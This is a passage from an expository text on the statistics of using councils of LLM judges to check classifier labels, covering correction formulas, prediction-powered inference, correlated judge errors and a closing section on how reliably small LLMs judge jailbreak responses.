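Suppose the team in the 70% example has 10,000 verdicts and 200 golden items, 140 correct and 60 wrong. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.000016, 0.000166 and 0.000371. Their sum divided by 0.5² is 0.0022, so the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. If the team ignored the council and counted the classifier's errors in the golden set, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The correction removes the bias, but the result is less precise than the estimate from the golden set alone. Collecting more verdicts would barely help, because only the first term depends on M, and it is 3% of the total.

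A better council, with s = 0.97 and a = 0.10, lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. Matching that without a council would take about 620 expert labels. Most of the improvement comes from the denominator, because the gap between s and a has grown from 0.50 to 0.87. A smaller gap magnifies errors in q, s and a, and at a gap of zero the formula is undefined. The council in the running example falls between these two, with a standard error of 2.0 points against 2.1 for the golden set alone, so under this formula its 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing to the estimate.

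Choi and colleagues checked how often real judges meet this condition. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, for 56 pairs in total. The correction would have needed fewer human labels than direct counting in only six of those pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, each human label was worth 1.45 labels used in direct counting. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate, but each human label was worth only a quarter of one. When most answers are right, a judge can reach high accuracy by accepting nearly all of them, which leaves a small gap between s and a.

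These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that the team can choose how many correct and wrong items go into the golden set. However, other methods make better use of the same labels and would improve on these figures.

We can compare those methods using the two councils from the worked example. The "lenient" council accepts 95% of correct labels and 45% of wrong ones, and the "sharp" council accepts 97% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones.

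### A test for meeting a standard

Often a team needs to show only that a classifier is good enough, for example that it mislabels fewer than 35% of comments. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this. The paper counts flagged errors rather than accepted labels, so in the notation used here its true positive rate is 1 − a, its false positive rate is 1 − s, and its failure rate is 1 − θ.

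The test presumes that the classifier fails the standard and certifies it only if the evidence makes that implausible. Let t be the error rate that the team will tolerate. A classifier with exactly that error rate would lead the council to reject a share r of its labels:

r = (1 − a)t + (1 − s)(1 − t)

A lower rejection rate suggests that the classifier is better than required. But r depends on estimates of s and a, so Feng and colleagues add a safety margin and certify the classifier only if the council rejects less than:

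r − 1.645 × √[ r(1 − r)/M + t²a(1 − a)/n₀ + (1 − t)²s(1 − s)/n₁ ]

Using 1.645 gives a classifier that fails the standard at most about a 5% chance of being certified. The last two terms under the root make the threshold "variance-corrected". They grow when the golden set is small, which lowers the threshold and makes certification harder.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30% of comments, as before, and the team will tolerate 35%. If the golden set and the councils show exactly the rates expected of them, the results are:

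| Evidence | Share that counts against the classifier | Must be below | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 golden items alone | 30.0% | 29.5% | No |
| Lenient council and golden set | 20.0% | 18.3% | No |
| Sharp council and golden set | 29.1% | 30.6% | Yes |

Someone who took the lenient council's 20% rejection rate at face value would think the classifier had passed easily.

Feng and colleagues also derive when their test is more likely than direct counting to certify a good classifier. With plenty of verdicts and golden items, the condition is:

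(s − a)² > [ t²a(1 − a)/(1 − θ) + (1 − t)²s(1 − s)/θ ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ]

In the example, the lenient council's squared gap is 0.25, below the right-hand side of 0.62. The sharp council's squared gap is 0.76, well above its right-hand side of 0.26. A second version of the condition uses the actual numbers of correct and wrong golden items. If the golden set happens to contain few wrong labels, the council has to be better to meet this version.

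The experiments closely resemble the running example. Two small LLMs, Qwen2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, labelled online comments from the Jigsaw dataset as toxic or not, and larger models judged the labels. The judges' prompt included the classifier's label and a warning that it might be wrong. Feng and colleagues drew new samples 1,000 times for each combination and compared their test with direct counting. Both methods kept wrong certifications to about 5%. With a capable judge, the judge-based test was much better than direct counting at certifying good classifiers. Its advantage was larger for weak classifiers than for strong ones. Tests on hateful tweets and on the safety of a chatbot's answers gave similar results.

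In a simulation, the researchers had the judge catch 95% of classifier errors throughout while rejecting a growing share of correct labels. By the time it rejected half of them, the test had lost its advantage over direct counting. A hypothetical test that knew s and a exactly beat every practical method, which suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from having to estimate them.

A very small golden set can lead to the wrong verdict. In one case, a classifier mislabelled 41% of tweets, above the tolerance of 30%. In a golden set of 25 tweets, the judge happened to reject 9 of the 17 correct labels, far above its true rate. By that estimate, a classifier with an error rate of exactly 30% would have 67% of its labels rejected. The judge rejected only 45% of this classifier's labels, so the test wrongly certified it. Another golden set of 25 tweets happened to contain only three classifier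 errors, so direct counting certified the classifier, but the judge-based test did not.

Feng and colleagues also tried a council of two judges on the Jigsaw comments. One judge's prompt listed types of unsafe content, the other's listed types of safe content, and the council rejected a label only if both judges did. According to the paper, the council caught more classifier errors and rejected fewer correct labels than either of two single prompts. Requiring agreement would be expected to reduce rejections of correct labels, but it can't increase the number of errors caught, because the council catches only the errors that both judges catch. Differences between the prompts or the runs presumably explain that increase, so the experiment is weak evidence for the council itself.

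Prior knowledge can replace some golden labels. If a team is certain that its council accepts fewer than 20% of wrong labels, it can discard higher estimates of a. Feng and colleagues found this most useful with fewer than 50 golden items, but if the limit is wrong, the test may certify bad classifiers too often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into a constrained estimate, and has a version for judges that do better on some kinds of output than on others.

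### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the golden set only to learn s and a. It ignores the most direct evidence in it, which is that the classifier was right on 140 of 200 items. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses that evidence as well. It starts from the council's acceptance rate on all the other items and adds the council's average error on the golden set:

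estimate = acceptance rate on the other items + (accuracy in the golden set − acceptance rate in the golden set)

The lenient council accepts 80% of the golden items, but only 70% of them are correct, so the method subtracts 10 points from the council's acceptance rate of 80%. The estimate is again 70%, but its standard error is smaller.

A poor council can still make this estimate worse than the golden set alone. A tuned version, often called PPI++, therefore takes a weighted average of the two estimates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the weight that minimises the error. It is high when the council's acceptances closely track the classifier's correctness and zero when they are unrelated, so with the ideal weight the council can never do harm. In practice a team has to estimate the weight too, which adds some error when the golden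 set is small. For 200 golden items and 10,000 other verdicts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Method | Lenient council | Sharp council |
|---|---|---|
| Golden set alone | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Correction formula | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Tuned version | 2.7 | 1.6 |

In the running example, the tuned version reduces the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.5, whereas the correction formula reduces it only to 2.0. Feng and colleagues also found in their experiments that tests based on prediction-powered inference usually beat their own, especially with poor judges. In defense of their approach, they say that it shows how good the judge is, which helps a team choose one.

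Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula also stays unbiased when the classifier's accuracy differs between the golden set and the rest of the data, provided that s and a are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference and related methods can become biased in that situation. The tuned method is generally the better choice when the golden set is random, but a golden set that over-represents classifier errors requires the formula or a weighting scheme.

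### Why a council rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on these methods. Let ρ be the correlation between whether the classifier is right and whether the council accepts its label. No unbiased method of this kind can make each golden label worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, however many verdicts a team collects. If the council's verdicts are no more accurate than the classifier's labels, and at least half of the verdicts are right, then ρ² is at most one half. Each golden label is then worth at most two labels, so the council saves at most half of the expert work.

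A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the classifier and the council each mislabel 10% of comments, but never the same ones. This is the best case for these error rates, because the council catches every classifier mistake. But it also rejects the classifier's correct labels on the 10% of comments it mislabels itself, so half of its rejections are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 200 golden labels combined with the council's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 360 golden labels alone. If the council shares half of the classifier's errors, as the evidence on shared mistakes suggests, the 200 labels are equivalent to about 250. If it shares all of them, it accepts every label and adds no information.

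The limit doesn't apply to a council that is more accurate than the classifier, but such a council may still save few golden labels. The lenient council's verdicts are right 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the classifier's labels, yet they make each golden label worth only about 1.5 labels used without the council. The sharp council's verdicts are right 95% of the time and make each golden label worth more than four. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to this case, showing that if the council makes half as many mistakes as the classifier, each golden label is worth at most four.

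The researchers tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, using models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 as judges. The multiplier stayed below two in nearly every case, even for some judges that were better than the model they assessed. The main exceptions involved judging the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no always helped, but not enough to change the overall result. A council could provide a similar graded score by reporting how many of its members voted to accept.

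Large LLMs checking a small, cheap classifier may be accurate enough for the limit not to apply. It does apply if the classifier is better than the LLMs at its narrow task, as one trained on thousands of expert labels might well be.

A judge's agreement with experts does not reliably predict how many labels it saves. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can match the correct labels at any rate below 100% and still save none. High agreement also doesn't make the raw acceptance rate safe for comparing classifiers. With 95% agreement, the acceptance rate can be five points too high for one classifier and five points too low for another, so without further assumptions the ranking is certain to be correct only when the two differ by more than ten points.

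### Choosing which items people label

All the methods so far use an existing golden set, but a team can often gain more by using the council to decide which items the experts should label. In the running example, experts could label 100 of the 8,900 comments whose labels the council accepts and 100 of the 1,100 whose labels it rejects. They would find about 98 correct labels among the accepted comments and 27 among the rejected ones. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated accuracy of 0.89 × 97.8% + 0.11 × 27.3%, or 90%. The standard error is 1.4 points, slightly smaller than that of tuned prediction-powered inference with 200 random items.

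The weights are essential. If the team pooled the 200 comments and calculated the council's error rates without weights, it would find a sensitivity of 78% instead of 97% and a false-acceptance rate of 3% instead of 20%. Putting those rates into the correction formula would give an accuracy of about 115%.

Choi and colleagues tested a similar design that needs no council. They grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, drew a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. The models were badly overconfident, but this did no harm because the method uses confidence only to form the groups. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 human labels, the typical error in estimating it was 2.5 points when each group's sample was proportional to its size, slightly below the standard error of 2.8 points for a simple random sample. Drawing equal samples from every group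 raised the typical error to 4.6 points because too many labels went to groups with few answers.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, decide item by item whether to request a human label. Several LLM judges assess each new item, and the system uses their verdicts and all the human labels so far to predict how uncertain the human label is. It then sends the item to a person with a probability that rises with that uncertainty but never falls to zero. To correct for this uneven sampling, the system weights each human label by the inverse of its selection probability, so a label that had a 10% chance of being collected counts ten times.

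The estimate remains valid even if the judges are biased, badly calibrated or strongly correlated, because its validity depends on the selection probabilities, which the system sets. Poor judges only make it less precise. Earlier methods of this kind, known as active statistical inference, already used a model's uncertainty to choose items. Gao and colleagues add a way to combine several judges' outputs and a guarantee that holds after every new label. A team that checks an ordinary confidence interval after each label and stops when it likes the result will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. With this method, the team can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough without exceeding that rate.

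In a test with three LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385 random labels if the team fixes the number in advance and checks the results only once, so being able to stop early more than doubles the number of labels required. The method therefore suits continuous monitoring of a classifier better than a single check.

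When experts can label several things about each item, a team must also decide which labels to collect. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) studied systems that look up documents and then answer a question. They learned more about whether a system answered or declined when it should from labels on whether the lookup succeeded than from labels on whether the answer was right. Their model combines human labels with an LLM judge's verdicts on both lookup success and answer correctness, and allows the judge's errors on the two to be related.

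### What the golden set must provide

The simplest way to meet the assumptions of these methods is to draw the golden set at random from the items the council will judge. A golden set of old, easy or user-reported comments can give the wrong s and a. Lee and colleagues' result allows the share of correct labels to differ between the golden set and the other items, but not the kinds of mistakes. If the mislabelled comments are mostly obvious insults in the golden set and mostly sarcasm elsewhere, the council will accept a larger share of wrong labels than it did on the golden set.

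Replacing the classifier can have the same effect. Suppose the lenient council accepts 45% of the old classifier's errors but 55% of the new one's, and both classifiers are 70% accurate. The acceptance rate rises from 80% to 83%, and the formula with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 76%, so the team would wrongly conclude that accuracy had improved by six points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the gap between s and a was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A comparison on these questions that used shared error rates confidently picked the wrong model as better. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing golden labels between them. This measurement itself requires some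 golden labels for each model.

The size a golden set needs to be depends on the precision required. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within plus or minus three points, with 95% confidence, a team needs about 385 random items without a council, or about 180 with the council from the running example and tuned prediction-powered inference. For the correction formula, the split between correct and wrong labels also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then adding more of whichever contributes most to the uncertainty. For the lenient council, the best split of 200 items is roughly 100 to 100 rather than 140 to 60, although this reduces the standard error only from 4.7 points to 4.3. Finding the extra wrong labels also takes work, because an expert has to review items to identify them.

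Rare classes need many more items. If a classifier finds around 70% of toxic comments, estimating that share to within ten percentage points would take about 80 toxic comments. If 5% of comments are toxic, getting that many would take a random sample of about 1,600 comments.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for such a classifier, because moderation teams usually want its precision, the share of comments it labels toxic that really are, and its recall, the share of toxic comments it finds. Each requires its own estimate, with s and a measured separately for the "toxic" and "not toxic" labels. Precision is easier to estimate, because experts can read a sample of the comments the classifier labelled toxic. Recall also depends on the toxic comments the classifier missed, which are scattered among thousands of harmless ones.

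Suppose another classifier labels 600 of 10,000 comments toxic, and 360 of those comments are actually toxic. The council disputes 250 of the other 9,400 labels, and experts find that 100 of those comments are toxic. That leaves 9,150 comments that neither the classifier nor the council flagged as toxic. If experts read a random sample of 200 of these and find no toxic ones, the estimated recall is 360 out of 460, or 78%. If they find one, it represents about 46 toxic comments among the 9,150, and the estimate falls to 71%. If they find two, the estimate is 65%. The council narrows the search, but the recall estimate still depends heavily on how many missed toxic comments turn up in the sample.

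Finally, a team must not measure its council on the same items that it used to improve the prompts. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on 100 golden items, and every prompt is really 85% accurate. If the results were independent, the best prompt would score about 92% by luck alone. Different prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it always favours the chosen prompt. Feng and colleagues therefore require a separate set for choosing the judge. If a team has to reuse its golden set, they advise a stricter test, such as one that divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of judges tried, which gives 0.25% each for 20 prompts. Setting aside part of the golden set is simpler, but it leaves fewer items for measuring s and a.

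## Experiments that compare councils with single judges

A team can use the same golden set to measure a council and each of its members, and so check whether the council's vote is better than one good judge. Researchers have made this comparison on many datasets since 2024, and the result depends heavily on which single judge they choose.

### Three small models against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known early case for councils. At the time, most researchers used a single large model such as GPT-4 as a judge. Verga and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They tested this council on five sets of questions with reference answers and one set of open-ended chatbot requests.

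On the question sets, each judge compared a model's answer with the reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. Cohere's annotators marked the same answers. On three of the sets, the judges' agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
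| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. Running all three small models cost $1.25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $4.25 per million output tokens, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. On the chatbot requests, the panel's scores for the competing models correlated at 0.92 with public voting results, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4's scores.

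However, the panel's kappa was only 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member's on the first two sets, and 0.006 lower on the third. Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three, so most of the panel's lead came from GPT-4's weakness at this task. The prompt caused part of that weakness. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.

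The panel had a clearer advantage in scoring different models evenly. On one set of harder questions, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. On another set, the difference between the panel's accuracy estimates and the annotators' had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the judge with the largest spread. Even scoring matters most to a team comparing several classifiers.

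### Councils on matters of opinion

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2024) tested a much larger council on a task without correct answers. Twenty models responded to 100 personal dilemmas, such as whether to tell your parents that your brother is being bullied when he has begged you not to. All twenty then judged every response against one from a fixed reference model. Separately, 102 people compared responses from nine of the models.

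The council's ranking of those nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.92, and a single judge, DBRX Instruct, reached 0.917. The council separated 90.5% of pairs of models, meaning that their confidence intervals did not overlap, while the average judge separated 53.3%. But the 90.5% figure treats the twenty verdicts on each comparison as independent evidence, which makes the intervals too narrow if the judges share errors. When the researchers reduced the twenty verdicts to one majority verdict, the council separated 73.7% of pairs, the same as the best single judge, Mistral Large.

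The large council reduced the effect of individual judges' bias. Twelve of the twenty models rated their own responses more highly than the council did, but excluding these self-ratings left the overall ranking much the same. In simulations, judges that answered at random did less damage to larger councils. Adding judges helped less once a council had around nine.

Voting could not remove a bias built into the test. Qwen1.5-110B unexpectedly came first, ahead of GPT-4o, and the researchers suspect that it benefited from being compared with the reference model, Qwen1.5-32B, a smaller model from the same family.

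### Nine judges against the best one

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, compares councils mainly with the best single judge. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets and counted the most common of each item's 100 human labels as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations for a short sequence of events. Kohli also used RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers.

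| Dataset | Council of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The council performed as well as its best member on MNLI and worse than it on the other three datasets. The effective number of votes was close to two on all four. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. These 51 items include the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong.

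Adding judges often made the council less accurate. Dropping any one of six members raised its accuracy on MNLI. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the four judges after the first added about one vote in total.

Kohli then tried to make the judges less alike. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and raising the temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94 and cut the council's accuracy to 69.2%, perhaps because the reasoning led the models to the same mistakes. In each of these tests all nine judges received the same new prompt, so the results are weak evidence about councils in which each judge has a different prompt.

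Choosing models from different companies helped only slightly. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three pairs with the highest error correlations each combined models from different companies, and the highest was 0.60, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

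More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2% and did not change the scores on the other datasets. A method that also accounted for error correlations raised the RewardBench score from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered the AlphaNLI score from 88.7% to 86.2%. Apart from that unstable method, no technique closed more than 11% of the gap between the council and nine independent judges, and Dawid-Skene estimation closed the most, on AlphaNLI.

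### Ambiguous items and newer models

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. At least 80% of people agreed on a label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Among the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had no label that half the people chose, and on average 35% of people chose the council's answer. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 clear items.

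Kohli's panel is also dated. It included GPT-4o and two Llama 4 models, and newer models might be more independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on the same three datasets. It measured 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, fewer than Kohli found with nine older judges.

They also tested 32 judges on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a task very close to the running example. This panel provided 1.68 effective votes, and a majority of the five most accurate judges matched the majority human label on only 68.5% of comments. Ordinary traffic should be easier because borderline cases were unusually common in this sample. The researchers drew equal numbers of comments from five bands, based on the share of people who called each comment toxic.

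For borderline comments, a team may want to know what share of people would call each one toxic. If 60% of people would, ideally 60% of the judges would too. By this standard, the votes of all 32 judges were about as accurate as the labels of 1.5 randomly chosen people, so two human raters per comment would have given a better estimate.

Li and colleagues had more success by choosing members carefully. They scored every possible panel of five or seven judges and found that the most accurate individual judges never formed the best panel. Replacing one or two top judges with models that ranked 15th or lower could raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the replaced judges largely duplicated other strong members. These gains are probably overestimated, since the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items.

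They also changed the order of the answer options in one judge's prompt at a time. This made the panel's errors more alike in 37 of 91 cases. Reordering options is a mild change, and prompts with different definitions or examples might make the judges' errors differ more.

### The best judge is known only afterwards

The comparison in Kohli's table gives the single judge an advantage because, as Kohli acknowledges, the "best single judge" was identified using the correct labels. A team without labels could have picked any of the nine judges. On MNLI their accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8% and averaged 67.5%, so the council's 72.0% was 4.5 points above the average for a judge picked at random. Results on other benchmarks would not have been a reliable guide either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench but came third on MNLI, with 68.3%.

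A council therefore protects a team against picking a bad judge, but on SNLI it was 6.5 points less accurate than the best judge.

A council protects a team against choosing a bad judge, but this protection is less valuable when the team has a golden set. Suppose a team is choosing between two judges whose true accuracies are 85% and 82% and whose errors correlate at 0.4. On 200 golden items, the better judge would score higher roughly 85% of the time, and choosing the wrong one would lower accuracy by only three points. On 50 items, the better judge would score higher about 70% of the time. Larger differences are easier to detect, so even a modest golden set protects a team from very bad judges.

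Experiments on question answering suggest that a majority vote among models is seldom more accurate than the best model in the group. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined groups of three models on three benchmarks. The majority vote was more accurate than the best member in 10% of groups on difficult exam questions, 5% on questions about common misconceptions and 0.6% on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Many of these groups presumably mixed strong and weak models, which makes it harder for a vote to beat the best member. Even so, every group had room to improve on its best member, because other members correctly answered some questions that it got wrong.

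*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states this as a formal limit. If every member is wrong on a share β of items, no vote among them can be right on more than 1 − β. β cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models alone. When 67 models attempted a set of mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that all members of a council can be wrong together more often than their pairwise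 correlations imply.

As a counterexample, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which three pooled models agreed with expert marks better than the best of the three did alone. The gain was up to 0.15 on a version of kappa for graded marks. Pooling marks has an advantage over pooling labels, because a strict grader and a lenient one can cancel each other out.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against discarding weak judges when labelled data is available. Li used such data to turn the judges' verdicts into probabilities, and compared a full panel with one limited to the most accurate judges. The full panel gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks and, on one, halved the calibration error, which is the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual results. Even a judge that is usually wrong can help if its mistakes are predictable, since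 the method can learn to treat its "yes" as a "no". This is consistent with Kohli's finding that weighting barely helps, because extra judges may improve the estimate of how likely a label is to be correct without often changing which label is chosen.

### Different companies and different kinds of judge

Kim and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on why voting gains so little. Besides the answer-key experiment, they compared the mistakes of 349 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random guesses would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

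Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In the second collection, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. A team that picks the strongest model from each company may therefore get a less varied council than it expects.

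With only two labels, two wrong judges always give the same answer, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong at once. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement when both accept the same false claim. They show that it depends on three numbers:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two judges accept, and r is the correlation between those errors. Suppose two toxicity judges each accept 20% of the classifier's wrong labels, with r = 0.36. Both accept the same wrong label 9.8% of the time. If r drops to 0.26, that rate falls to 8.2%. If r stays at 0.36 but both judges are slightly stricter, each accepting 15% of wrong labels, the rate falls to 6.8%.

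The experiments, on 15 models from five families, fit this arithmetic. The researchers used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring it for a particular pair is far more informative than checking which companies made the models.

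LLM judges can make the same mistakes as a different kind of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, measured how often LLM judges repeat the errors of decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges assessed work such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. From the seven sets with graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch selected the 84 errors on which the decision model Jev had been most confident. Three LLM judges assessed the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% of the verdicts would have done so. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

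More expensive LLMs and longer reasoning did not remove the overlap with Jev. A jury that took the median verdict never beat its most accurate member by a statistically significant margin. Using a decision model for the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to one of the cheaper LLM judges saved money, but it raised accuracy at most 2.7 points above the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the confidence threshold.

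Some of the labels are debatable, as in Kohli's data. Where several people had rated each case, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

### From benchmarks to a classifier in use

Jev works much like a classifier, so its errors are the ones in these experiments that most resemble the mistakes a council has to catch. In blind relabelling, the three LLM judges would have endorsed nearly all of its 84 most confident errors. Those are extreme cases, but the judges also repeated Jev's errors more often than chance when all its errors were counted. A team should therefore include labels that its classifier was sure of in the golden set, and check whether the council's false-acceptance rate is higher for them.

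The other experiments mostly measure judges' accuracy on a benchmark, which does not determine how many of a particular classifier's mistakes they will accept. The most accurate judge on a benchmark might be the worst at spotting the errors of a classifier trained on that judge's labels. In that case, a mixed council could be worth using even if it were slightly less accurate on the benchmark.

A team can compare its council directly with its best judge, but doing so on random golden items is inefficient. Suppose the two disagree on 20 of 200 golden comments, and the judge is right on 13 of those and the council on 7. The judge is three percentage points more accurate on this sample, but 20 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The team would need around 860 random comments to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

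However, only the comments on which the council and the single judge disagree affect the comparison, and the team can find those without experts. It can run both on all 10,000 comments and ask experts to label a random sample of the roughly 1,000 disagreements. The team would then need about 85 expert labels instead of 860. These labels would also show whether the council or the judge accepts more of the classifier's mistakes, but they wouldn't reveal mistakes that both accept.

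## Tests on safety and moderation labels

Safety and moderation classifiers decide, for example, whether a comment is toxic or whether a chatbot's answer helps someone do harm. Capable judges can help certify these classifiers, as Feng and colleagues found with toxicity labels. But in other tests on similar labels, some judges did much worse than the classifier they might have been asked to check, and others did well overall but got almost every example of one class wrong.

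### When the judge is weaker than the classifier

Researchers who test a chatbot's defences send it harmful requests and count how often it complies. An automated judge usually does the counting. It is either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general LLM with a prompt. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the two kinds on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and their majority label counted as correct. Gao's figures imply that 270 responses were harmful and 326 harmless, and that the judges performed as follows:

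| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 0.974 | 0.835 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 0.648 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 0.174 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.889 |

The classifier was right on 90% of the responses, and the three LLMs on 77%, 62% and 57%. If a team used Qwen2.5-7B to check the classifier by blind relabelling, the classifier's apparent accuracy would be at most 56%, because it flags 315 responses and the judge flags only 50, so they disagree on at least 265. A classifier that called every response harmless would score far higher, at 92%, because it would agree with the judge on 546 responses, even though its real accuracy is 55%.

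A majority vote among the three LLMs would catch at most 63 of the 270 harmful responses, compared with 175 for Phi alone, because any majority must include a Qwen model and the two Qwen models caught at most 63 between them. If one vote were enough to flag a response, the council would catch at least 175, with at most 46 false alarms.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported share of harmful responses by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this changes 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changes 8.4% to 7.9%, still far below the true share, because precision doesn't account for harmful responses the judge misses. The correction formula based on both error rates does account for them. But this judge flags 17% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones, and because these rates differ by only 16 percentage points, the formula would magnify any error in the measured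 flagging rate about sixfold.

The dataset was originally built to validate a classifier. The three LLMs are small, and Gao ran them in compressed form without tuning their prompts. Larger models with better prompts would probably do better, but a team that wants to check millions of labels cheaply might well choose judges of this size.

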